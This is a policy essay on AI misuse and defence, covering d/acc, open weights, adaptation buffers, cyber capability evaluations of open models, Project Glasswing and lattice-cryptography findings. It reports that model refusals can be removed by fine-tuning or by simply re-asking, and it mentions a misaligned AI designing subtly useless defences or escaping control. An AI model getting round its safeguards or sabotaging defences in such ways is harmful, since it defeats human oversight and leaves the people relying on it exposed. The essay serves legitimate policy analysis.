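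It's also hard to say which technologies are defensive. A program that finds flaws in software helps attackers as well as defenders, and research on vaccines can teach people about dangerous viruses. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, observes that Buterin's essay combines ideas that people often think are in tension, and isn't simply a call to stop, slow down or go faster. That makes the programme easy to agree with in general, but its supporters still have to judge each technology separately.

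Superintelligence might also arrive before the defences are ready. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin proposed making people legally liable for the harm their AI causes. If that isn't enough, he would consider a "soft pause" that cuts the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would need new signatures every week from three international bodies to keep running. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so the bodies couldn't shut down only one country's machines.

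The best-known advocate of spreading protection would distribute the defences but let three institutions stop most of the world's AI in an emergency. This is consistent if the institutions can only stop AI and can't use it, though they would still have a great deal of power over everyone who depends on it.

### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Zuckerberg also makes a balance of power "the foundation of safety" in his August 2026 essay. Unlike Buterin, who wants to speed up particular protective technologies, he wants everyone to have general superintelligence and to decide for themselves what to do with it.

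He argues that people disagree about what makes a good life and that democracy and economics have produced no single objective answer, so neither an AI nor a small group of experts should choose for everyone. He adds that great inventions often came from outside established institutions, as when the Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle shop, worked out how to fly. He also thinks that hoping for a benevolent absolute power has historically turned out badly.

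These are good reasons to let people invent things, but weaker reasons to expect safety. An inventor has to succeed only once for everyone to benefit, so it makes sense to let many people try. But an attacker may also have to succeed only once, so letting many people try can also make harm more likely.

Meta has a clear commercial interest in this philosophy. It plans to supply personal agents, which people could use through devices such as its glasses, and to charge for more compute than the free version provides. Strict limits on who may use superintelligence would shrink that market. Companies that sell verified access also have an interest in restrictions, so commercial motives do little to show which side is right, but Meta's interest is a reason to look for the parts of the argument that the essay develops least.

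Zuckerberg promises privacy options under which nobody else can access what a user shares with an agent, and compares this to encryption on WhatsApp. That would protect people from snooping by companies and governments. However, if Meta can't see what an agent is doing, it will also have trouble noticing that someone is using one to plan an attack. A hosted service with strong privacy could therefore lose one of the main safety advantages of hosting.

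Critics had already attacked the idea that equal access makes people safe. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Mowshowitz responds to the view that the best answer to a bad person with a dangerous model is a good person with the same model. He calls this "the bad scenario", though it's better than the bad person having the stronger model. He wants defenders to have an advantage, which equal access rules out by definition.

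He makes a related point about open weights in *AI #179 Part 2*, during a dispute over a federal bill. He argues that a law can't deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anyone publish any open model, whatever the government decides about the danger. This is right if some published model could cause a catastrophe, since nobody could take it back. Supporters of open models mostly dispute whether any model so far has been that dangerous. The objection doesn't apply to Zuckerberg's hosted agents, because Meta could still switch them off, but that control also means they do less to disperse power.

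Members of the Yak Collective raised the more practical difficulty that centralisation is sometimes natural. Railways in the 1800s took so much capital that ordinary tinkerers couldn't build their own. Training a frontier model is probably closer to building a railway than to working in a bicycle shop, in that many people can use the result but a few companies decide what gets built.

### Resilience instead of restriction

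Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have a similar preference, though their forecast is nearly the opposite of Zuckerberg's, who expects people to use superintelligence within a few years. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly even when the technology is ready. On this view, there is no short, decisive race to win.

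They prefer resilience to nonproliferation, their term for limits on who can build or obtain powerful models. They think such limits are hard to enforce, because falling costs let more and more developers train a model of any given ability. The limits would also leave customers with fewer suppliers, so a fault in one model could affect more of society.

They also doubt that developers can prevent misuse within the model. An email asking an employee to open a document might be ordinary office work or the start of a break-in, and the model writing it often can't distinguish the two. The company's email filter can examine the sender and the link, and the employee's computer can block the program behind it. So they would put much of the defence in systems like these, where the harmful act takes place.

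This works well for a fraudulent email, because there are several more chances to stop the attack after someone writes the email. It works less well if the information itself is dangerous and there is little defence later on.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that resilience is useful whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology, as they forecast, while nonproliferation could make things worse if it does. But unnecessary restrictions are usually reversible, unlike the release of a model that proves dangerous. And if the forecasts of an intelligence explosion in 2027 are right, society won't have the decades to adapt that Narayanan and Kapoor's approach relies on.

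### Buterin's reply to Alexander

Vitalik Buterin isn't sure which forecast is right, but in his reply to Alexander he argues that both count against plan C, in which careful companies race ahead so that they can pause later. If AI is "only" as important as the industrial revolution, a small group in one country shouldn't decide who becomes a first-class or second-class citizen of the new world. If superintelligence could destroy the world within three years, people who believe this shouldn't be building it at full speed.

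His main argument uses an idea from one of Alexander's own essays, *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons*. Symmetric weapons, such as violence, work as well for bad people as for good ones, so people who rely on them can win only by coincidence. Asymmetric weapons work better for people who are right. Alexander's example was logical debate, since under ideal conditions the side with the truth has the better evidence.

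Building the strongest AI first is a symmetric weapon, because it would give a careless company or a dictatorship as much power as a careful company. Much of d/acc looks like a search for asymmetric weapons. Fixing a security flaw or ventilating a building well helps people who want to be left alone more than people who want to attack them.

Buterin adds that in a typical conflict, both sides may have sincere and equally valid reasons to think they are right, and each may ruin the world by showing the other no mercy. He thinks AI circles in the San Francisco Bay Area have moved from seeking large coalitions to relying on small ones, and that this explains both plan C and cruder calls for American dominance. For similar reasons, he sympathises with open-weight developers in China and elsewhere. He struggles to take seriously the term "distillation attackers", a label for companies that train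 their models on the outputs of stronger ones.

Part of the argument is practical and doesn't depend on any theory of ethics. Every leading company can consider itself the careful one, but if they all follow plan C, they all race, and none can be sure the others will stop when they say they will. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin warns that plan C could create mistrust even among laboratories that care about safety. He would rather see wider defensive capacity, broader access to open-weight AI, and split model weights, presumably so that no single holder could run a model alone.

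In a reply that Pace quotes, Alexander says he also prefers bargaining, but that the better side wouldn't be obliged to surrender if bargaining failed. He compares the situation to nuclear weapons as well as to Ukraine. He would welcome a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons but wouldn't want a country to give up its own while its enemies kept theirs.

That comparison fits if a careful company's AI can protect its owner without being used, as a deterrent does, but not if building the AI endangers everyone.

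Buterin seems right that plan C would be a terrible rule for everyone to follow, but that doesn't by itself show what a careful company should do when others are already following it. His alternative needs defences that are ready in time and good enough to protect people from whatever the careless companies build. He claims only medium confidence in his post and calls anyone with more confidence about the future of AI "totally crazy".

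### If one cheap attack can harm everyone

The most serious objection to spreading capability is that defenders might have to stop every attack, because attackers need only one to succeed. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear weapon at home from ordinary materials. Nearly everyone would have chosen not to, but among billions of people a few would have done it, and cities would probably not have survived.

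The arithmetic is simple. If each of *n* holders has an independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a chance of 0.1% per holder, the results are:

| Holders | Chance in one year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | more than 99.9% |

Every holder in the table is very reliable by ordinary standards. To bring the risk from 1,000 holders back down to 1% a year, defences would have to stop 99% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. With a million holders, they would have to stop 99.999%. Having mostly good people among the holders doesn't help unless they can stop the others.

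The 0.1% figure is only an illustration, and the assumption that every holder has the same chance of causing a catastrophe is clearly false. A thousand hospitals are much less dangerous than a thousand criminal groups. This favours verifying users, which usually requires a central verifier. The chances may not be independent either. If a catastrophe would come from a fault that all copies of a model share, the risk depends more on whether the fault exists than on the number of holders.

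Concentration doesn't remove the danger, since even ten holders would have about a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe over 70 years. A few holders might also each be more dangerous, because a monopoly tempts its owner to abuse it. One institution with a 1% yearly chance of seizing permanent power would be as risky as the ten holders in the table. Still, if a single cheap attack can harm everyone, a few unreliable holders are probably better than thousands of fairly reliable ones.

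Buterin accepts part of this. In October 2026, he supported the Chinese company Moonshot AI's decision to leave advanced attack skills out of a model's training data, according to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad*. He thinks restricting what a model can be used for is much less bad than restricting who can use it. In the formula, he would lower *p* and let *n* grow. Tiered access instead keeps the most dangerous functions available, but to fewer people.

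### How investment changes the balance

A cyberattack usually harms particular targets, and when more people have AI, more defenders have it too. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that in some kinds of conflict, including ground invasions and certain cyberattacks, increased investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. For example, an invader can find a gap in a long border when both armies are small, but not once both are large enough for the defender to cover the whole border.

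Software flaws can follow the same pattern. Suppose that a program has 100 flaws, that the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability *p*, and that the defender immediately repairs everything it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, which on average is

100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If the attacker and defender each find 10% of 100 flaws, the attacker can use the 9 that the defender missed. That number rises to 25 when each side finds 50%, then falls to 9 at 90% and about one at 99%. So as both sides' tools improve, the number of flaws the attacker can use nearly triples before falling almost to zero.

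This partly supports Mowshowitz's complaint about equal access. If the defender finds 90% of the flaws and the attacker 50%, the attacker has 5 usable flaws, compared with 25 when both find 50%. But the formula also applies only if the two sides' discoveries are independent. Two copies of the same model would tend to find the same flaws, so a defender who ran it first would already have repaired most of what the attacker found. Equal access might therefore be fairly safe for software makers who work quickly but quite dangerous for slower ones.

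Real software is less favourable to defenders in other ways. Programmers keep adding flaws, and repairs take time to reach users. A single flaw can also be enough for an attack. Even if each side has an independent 99% chance of finding each of 100 flaws, there is a 63% chance that the attacker finds at least one that the defender misses.

Buterin hopes to avoid much of this contest through formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program behaves as specified. AI could make these proofs much less work to write. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, so neither side can find one of that kind, but it can't help if the specification was wrong. iProUP reports that he has committed $40 million to secure hardware, biological defence and cybersecurity. He has also said he is betting about 90% of his net worth on AI helping cryptocurrency's defenders rather than destroying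 its security. The bet shows he means it, but it also gives him, like Zuckerberg, a financial interest in being believed.

### Biology and the untested defences

People who want capabilities to spread often make an exception for biology. A software maker can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, even if many owners install it late, but a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. Meanwhile, an infectious agent keeps spreading without further help from whoever released it. Biology is therefore much closer than most cybersecurity to the case in which one attack can harm everyone.

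The cleaner air and earlier detection that Buterin proposes would shift the balance towards defenders, perhaps by a lot. But owners would have to refit a very large number of buildings, while a developer can publish a model in an afternoon. This investment would eventually favour defenders, which is a reason to start building defences now but not to publish dangerous biological capabilities before those defences exist.

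Bengio and colleagues describe ways to build resilience, such as strengthening critical infrastructure, detecting AI-generated content, and preparing institutions to respond to new threats, but they find little evidence of how effective these are against harms from AI. Many of these measures have support because they sound sensible and have helped with other kinds of disaster.

Defences against a misaligned superintelligence would be the hardest to trust. People would probably ask advanced AI systems to design many of them, and a misaligned system could produce defences that were subtly useless. Using AIs from several independent developers would help if the AIs had different faults, but not if they had learned similar goals from similar training. Ordinary defences are easier to test. For example, a town can switch off the computers that run its water pumps for a day and see whether staff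 can keep the pumps going by hand.

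## How much time defenders have

Refitting ventilation, repairing old software and practising manual control of the pumps all take time, so whether defenders finish in time depends on how soon attackers get the abilities they are preparing for. So far, the strongest cyber abilities have appeared first in a few closed models and later in models that anyone can download. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this delay an adaptation buffer. During the buffer, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do, and most attackers can't do it yet.

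Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, points out, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that building a model with a given ability costs less over time. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, so a government can keep track of the few projects at the frontier, but it would struggle to permanently prevent people from obtaining a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. She imagines a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land because ordinary soil contains traces of it.

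Toner concludes that permanent restriction is the wrong goal and that society should use the delay to prepare. Her examples include teaching infrastructure operators about the attacks they are likely to face, building the newest models into defensive software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. Much of this needs no AI. She offers the list only as a sketch, since she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had made a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) for reducing the harm that a capability does once it has spread to a given extent.

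Toner limits the argument to people misusing AI. The argument is much weaker for an AI that escapes its developer's control, because that danger could begin inside the company before the capability spreads.

### How fast protection spreads

A simple model shows what a buffer of a given length is worth. Let *t* be the length of the buffer in months, and let *τ* (the Greek letter tau) be the typical time that an organisation takes to protect itself. If every organisation that is still exposed has the same chance of finishing the work in any given month, the share protected when the buffer ends is

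1 − exp(−*t*/*τ*)

After *τ* months, 63% of organisations have finished. The values of *τ* in the table are illustrative because nobody has measured *τ* for AI-assisted attacks. The two buffer lengths, however, are the ends of a range that AISI measured in 2026.

| Typical time to protect (*τ*) | Protected after 4 months | Protected after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 98% | 99.9% |
| 6 months | 49% | 69% |
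| 12 months | 28% | 44% |

Nearly all fast organisations are safe either way. For organisations that typically need a year, three more months raise the share that are safe from 28% to 44%, while halving the time they need raises it to 49% with no extra delay. The formula depends only on the ratio of *t* to *τ*, so helping everyone work twice as fast has the same effect as doubling the buffer.

That result is useful because different people control the two numbers. AI developers and governments largely determine the length of the buffer, while software vendors, local managers and whoever pays for their staff determine *τ*. A town can't persuade an AI company to wait, but it may be able to hire a technician.

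The formula leaves out a lot, and most of the omissions make it too optimistic:

- Everyone starts work on the first day. If organisations that need a year take two months to hear about the danger, only 15% of them have finished after four months.
- Every organisation has the same *τ*. If half need one month and half need twelve, 63% are safe after four months, but the slow half makes up more than 97% of those still exposed. Attackers can look for exactly these organisations, many of which are small and have no security staff.
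- Protection is complete and permanent. In practice a new capability may arrive before organisations have finished preparing for the last one.
- Nobody attacks early. A state might have a strong model of its own, or thieves might steal one.

Toner adds that someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave defenders no buffer. An omission in defenders' favour is that a single supplier can sometimes protect thousands of customers overnight with an automatic update, which would make the curve jump.

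### How far open models trail

Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the earliest closed model that did about as well as a given open model and counting the months between their releases. Estimates of the lag in general ability are fairly close. In late 2025, Epoch AI used its capabilities index to estimate an average of about three months, while AISI gives four to eight months, based on outside data.

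AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the gap that matters most for break-ins. The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from those a data analyst might manage to those that take an expert with over ten years of experience. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of nearly seven months. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months, so the gap seems to be shrinking.

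AISI didn't try hard to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The seven-month figure is the less reliable of the two because AISI had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The comparison only covers closed models up to February 2026. Two months later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen, and the institute says it can't predict from its results whether open models will repeat them.

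The same tests support Toner's point about cost. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model released five months later, cost $0.28 at advertised prices. An attacker who waited those five months could afford about 45 times as many attempts on the same budget.

In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested whether open models were catching up with the jump. They examined Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. A model gets credit for each stage it reaches between triggering a flaw and taking control of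 the target.

Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the leading American models' average as 76.2%, based on the institutes' results. The difference is even larger at the last stage, running any code the attacker likes. The American models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 never reached it. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same results. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

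Defenders can't count on the gap between 32% and 76% lasting long, because a difference in scores doesn't measure how many months it will take to close. In the same report, Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network in one of its ten attempts. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In AISI's earlier tests, GPT-5.5 had completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six.

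So about three months after the April jump, an open model could occasionally do what the closed models did more often. This is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, a failed attempt may set off an alarm, whereas the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for noisy behaviour. Kimi K3's results suggest that defenders have little time to secure weakly defended networks, and longer to prepare for attacks that require a new exploit against well-maintained software.

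### Ways to lengthen the buffer

Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Researchers can forecast a dangerous ability earlier, so that preparation starts sooner, or developers and governments can delay its spread. Forecasting seems to have the smaller downside, since it takes nothing away from anyone. Some AI companies, for example, run trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon. Toner thinks such evidence had already shown that models able to help novices create known pathogens were coming, and that work on defences should therefore begin at once.

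Delay usually takes the form of staged release, in which selected security teams get a model before everyone else. Open developers can do this too. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 under controlled conditions, then offered it more widely as a hosted service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The delay disadvantages everyone outside the first group. A clinic that needs an open model because its patient records can't leave the building must keep using an older one, and a utility left out of the early release learns of the danger no earlier than attackers do.

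One developer's delay also gives defenders less time than it seems to, because the buffer ends when any developer publishes the first sufficiently capable open model. If one company could publish in month 4 and a rival will publish in month 5, the first company extends the buffer by only one month if it waits until month 9.

The 30-day government review in a US order of June 2026 is another form of delay. If it added a full month to a four-month buffer, the share of slow organisations (*τ* = 12) that were ready would rise from 28% to 34%, but only if defenders had the model while the public waited. If nobody outside the government can use the model during the review, defenders start a month late while open developers in other countries keep working.

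In autumn 2026, Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. It removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the exercises used to train the model further, but kept general coding, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the filtered model scored 81.0% and a similar unfiltered version scored 90.5%. The filtered model failed twice as often, but it is still a capable attacker and did better than K3. Nobody outside the company has verified the results. Moonshot acknowledges that progress in general coding carries over to cyber tasks despite the filtering, as *Ethereum kurucusundan yapay zeka uyarısı* reports.

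Filtering's advantage over the usual safeguards is that it's hard to undo. Developers normally train a finished model to refuse harmful requests, and anyone who has the weights can reverse that training with a few examples. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers just asked again. Teaching a model an ability it never learned is much harder than removing its refusals, although users can supply some of the missing knowledge by giving it documents to read.

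Buterin, who supported Moonshot's decision because it restricts uses rather than users, says the world needs as much time as possible to review old code and formally verify new code. iProUP reports that he fears that if people handle this first wave of danger badly, it will lead to identity checks for every interaction, intrusive surveillance, and second-, third- or fourth-class access to AI for some people because of their credentials or nationality.

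The two kinds of restriction burden different people. If a developer removes attack skills from a model, defenders lose them too, and a small company can't use that model to test its own network as an intruder would. When OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models in its defence, The Decoder reports. If a provider checks users instead, verified defenders keep the full capability, but someone has to decide who counts as a defender, and an honest engineer may never qualify because of their country. Buterin's preference makes most sense where ordinary coding ability is enough for defence, and less sense where defenders have to imitate an attacker to test their security.

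Governments could try to extend the buffer much further by force. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that nuclear nonproliferation has required decades of diplomacy, an international inspectorate and even military confrontation. Nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium. Toner accepts limited delays but rejects indefinite ones for much the same reason, since each extra year would require monitoring more people with less effect.

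China may be moving towards restrictions of its own. Shortly before Moonshot's announcement, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting AI tools that discover vulnerabilities. If the final rules covered model weights, they could lengthen the buffer considerably, because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models. They would also cut off defenders abroad who rely on those models.

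### Making release depend on resilience

A developer that values protection over a fixed schedule could decide when to publish a model based on how well prepared society is. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) proposed this. The proposal comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which publishes the GLM models and so has a commercial interest in rules that permit open release.

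They ask developers to consider four things together: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what a well-resourced group could make it do after removing its safeguards, and how resilient society is. The first three determine the risk, and a model is too dangerous to publish when that risk exceeds what society can absorb. If society becomes more resilient, a model that is unacceptable one year might be acceptable two years later.

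Their decision rule has three zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights after checking that even maliciously altered versions would pose an acceptable risk. In the yellow zone, it releases the model in stages or only to approved users. In the red zone, it suspends release. Because nobody can withdraw a published model, they classify open models as dangerous at a lower level of capability than hosted ones. They also warn that a series of releases can add up to a large risk even if each one looks acceptable.

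This approach is sensible and fits Toner's argument, but it's hard to say whose resilience counts. Tse and colleagues write about "the receiving society", but an open model reaches many societies. People in a country with well-funded cyber defences and people in a country with almost none can download it within the same hour. A developer who releases a model once the better-prepared country is ready exposes the other, but may never publish anything if they wait for the least prepared country.

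They also rely on an overall judgement rather than a measured threshold. A developer could argue that publishing will improve resilience by giving defenders the model. This is sometimes true, but a company could say it about almost any release. A stricter rule might require that, say, 90% of critical organisations be protected first. In the simple model this takes 2.3 × *τ*, which is a little over two months if *τ* is one month and nearly 28 months if *τ* is a year. Few companies would hold back a product for 28 months while a rival was free to publish its own, so such a rule would probably work only if a government enforced it or defenders became much faster.

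### The encryption papers

The encryption findings of late 2026 are a useful test of these ideas because the protective work has been under way for years and has official timetables. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which protects data with mathematical problems about many-dimensional grids. Cryptographers value it because they expect it to withstand quantum computers, which could eventually break much of today's encryption.

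The main result is an attack on the mathematics behind two new standards, ML-KEM for setting up secure connections and ML-DSA for producing digital signatures. According to the company's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), the method would beat earlier ones on a quantum computer only for keys much larger than anyone uses, and it is far slower than existing methods for real keys.

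Independent reviewers told NPR that the necessary computer would require many more atoms than the observable universe contains, though one of them called the result theoretically surprising (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). Anthropic says the other three papers have reduced its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which both standards use, and increased its confidence in unstructured ones.

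Nobody has to replace ML-KEM or ML-DSA because of this. Organisations still relying on RSA and elliptic-curve encryption, which protect most of the web, do need to upgrade, for a reason that predates the papers. A far smaller quantum computer than the one in Anthropic's attack could break both. Anthropic and the outside cryptographers who reviewed the work recommend hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics so an attacker has to break all of them. They also recommend agile systems, in which an organisation can quickly replace a method if someone finds a flaw. Owners of very old equipment have a more pressing reason to act, because in September 2026 Google DeepMind reported two major weaknesses in systems using short, 1,024-bit RSA keys, according to IT Brew's *As AI models threaten to break advanced encryption*.

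The upgrade to quantum-proof encryption takes about a decade. The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic’s AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published the new standards in 2024 and that companies have only recently started to deploy them. In 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to identify what they need to replace by 2028, upgrade the most important systems by 2031 and finish by 2035. If 90% of organisations had upgraded by 2035, eleven years after the standards came out, *τ* would be almost five years. Only 7 to 11% of organisations would then upgrade within a buffer of four to seven months.

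Part of this buffer has already run out, because spies can store encrypted messages now and read them later. A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca adds the years data must stay secret to the years the upgrade will take. If the total is longer than the time until a suitable quantum computer exists, some secrets will come out too early. For example, a hospital that finishes upgrading in 2035 and must keep its records private for 20 years is at risk from any such machine built before 2055. IT Brew reports that the consultancy Forrester expects one by 2030, though such forecasts are very uncertain.

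Anthropic showed drafts of the papers to outside cryptographers and the US government, and researchers learned of the main finding after an invitation-only workshop at MIT in mid-November. By the last weekend of the month, rumours were circulating that AI companies had broken modern encryption. Specialists had about two weeks' notice before publication. Once the papers were published, anyone could study the method without downloading a model or getting past a safeguard. This was harmless because nobody can build the computer the method needs. If a future finding worked on ordinary computers, fewer than 1% of organisations would upgrade within two weeks at the present pace.

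Agility would help most in that situation. A browser maker can change its encryption in an automatic update, while the owner of an old pump controller may have to buy a new one. A security executive quoted in IT Brew advises asking suppliers for their upgrade plans and managing encryption centrally within the organisation, so that staff can change it in one place. An organisation that had already done this might switch methods in a few weeks.

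## Frontier models for selected defenders: flaws found and flaws fixed

Project Glasswing is probably the largest attempt so far to use an adaptation buffer to fix software flaws. Anthropic kept its strongest model from the public and gave access to organisations that maintain important software, centralising the capability with the aim of protection.

### Who got access

The model, Claude Mythos Preview, is general-purpose, and its skill at hacking came from its skill at writing and reasoning about code. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), by the launch on 7 April 2026 it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated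 tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

Anthropic thought the model could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company had no safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse and expected other developers to have similar models soon, so it gave selected defenders access first.

Eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, joined at the launch, and over 40 more received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in model usage and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The usage offer is worth up to 25 times the donations to groups that help people deal with the flaws the model finds, though partners can also use the model to write fixes.

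Starting with large suppliers makes sense, because a flaw that Microsoft fixes once is fixed for everyone who installs the update. Anthropic also used its announcement of this protective project to argue for staying ahead, writing that the new cyber capabilities were another reason for the US and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology".

On 2 June, about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries joined, including suppliers of power, water and health care, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The roughly 200 members were at most 0.2% of that number.

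In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which had until then given vetted security teams weaker models with reduced safeguards. CNA describes three tiers:

- The Defense tier covers work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reported flaws can apply.
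- The Red Team tier adds simulated attacks on systems whose owners have agreed to them. Only organisations can apply.
- The Specialized tier has the fewest restrictions and is for testing systems such as power grids, flight controls and transfers between banks. Anthropic vets each member together with the US government, and existing Glasswing members move into this tier.

Punto Informatico reports that applicants for the first tier need an identity check and a paid subscription. A maintainer working alone can therefore apply for a model that only large institutions had in April. The most dangerous uses remain under tight central control, and a foreign grid operator that wants them needs approval from an American company that consults the American government.

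OpenAI started two restricted programmes in the same period, Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* mentions both alongside Glasswing. When it announced GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI said it planned to use Daybreak to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards. OpenAI thus restricted only some of its model's functions, whereas Anthropic at first held back the whole model. The two companies' tiered access is now very similar. Glasswing is easier to assess because Anthropic publishes a running record of its open-source findings that outsiders can check.

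### From a suspicion to an installed fix

A model that searches code reports suspected flaws, and people have to turn those reports into fixes. Anthropic's public dashboard of its own scans of open-source software (Anthropic, 2026) gives the count at each stage as of 2 November.

Anthropic's models, which do the detection, produced 37,966 candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before anyone has checked it.

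Six outside security firms hired by Anthropic do most of the validation. They reproduce each problem, judge how serious it is and write a report. They had reviewed 6,376 candidates, or 17% of the total, and confirmed 6,009 as real.

The reports go to maintainers, the people who look after an open-source program, often without pay. Maintainers had received 1,862 reports that the firms had checked and another 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly, without an independent check. The firms had confirmed more than three times as many flaws as they had reported. Some of the unreported flaws were duplicates, but Anthropic says many confirmed flaws have yet to be reported because it and its partners lack the capacity.

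The maintainers decide whether a flaw matters, then write, test and release a fix. They had responded to 3,635 reports and fixed 629 flaws.

Everyone who uses the software has to install the patches themselves. Gunnar Hellekson, a Red Hat executive, estimates in TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* that Fortune 500 companies take over 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw, and small organisations may have nobody to do it.

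Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Adding Hellekson's 40 days gives about eight weeks from report to installation, well within a buffer of four to seven months. So people can patch a single flaw and install the fix in time if they start promptly.

Most flaws have to wait to be fixed, however. In early September, the dashboard listed 26,153 candidates and 421 patches, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). About two months later, it listed nearly 12,000 more candidates and 208 more patches. At that rate, maintainers would need well over three years to fix the 4,458 flaws already reported to them but not yet patched, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. Many of those flaws may not need fixing, but someone has to read each report to find out.

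### What partners found in their own software

Glasswing partners that searched their own products found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, CNA reports. Anthropic's scans of open-source software found about 5,500 more between April and October. People rated over 33,000 of the combined total as high or critical severity.

Punto Informatico reports that the 129,000 comes from a survey of 33 organisations. That is an average of about 3,900 each. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. The 33 are about a sixth of the 200 or so members, so that estimate is roughly what you would get if the others had found nearly as much on average. This may be too generous, because organisations with impressive results are probably more likely to answer a survey, and most of the others joined only in June.

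Punto Informatico also reports over 9,300 patches for partners' and open-source software combined. The dashboard had only 629 open-source patches even in November, so if Anthropic counted both in the same way, at least about 8,600 of the 9,300 were for partners' software. That would be about 7% of the 129,000. The real share could be higher, since one patch can fix several flaws and partners may have released more since they answered. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly fix what they find in their own products, so outsiders can't check.

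The clearest success came from Mozilla, a partner that both found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. It had found less than a tenth as many in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

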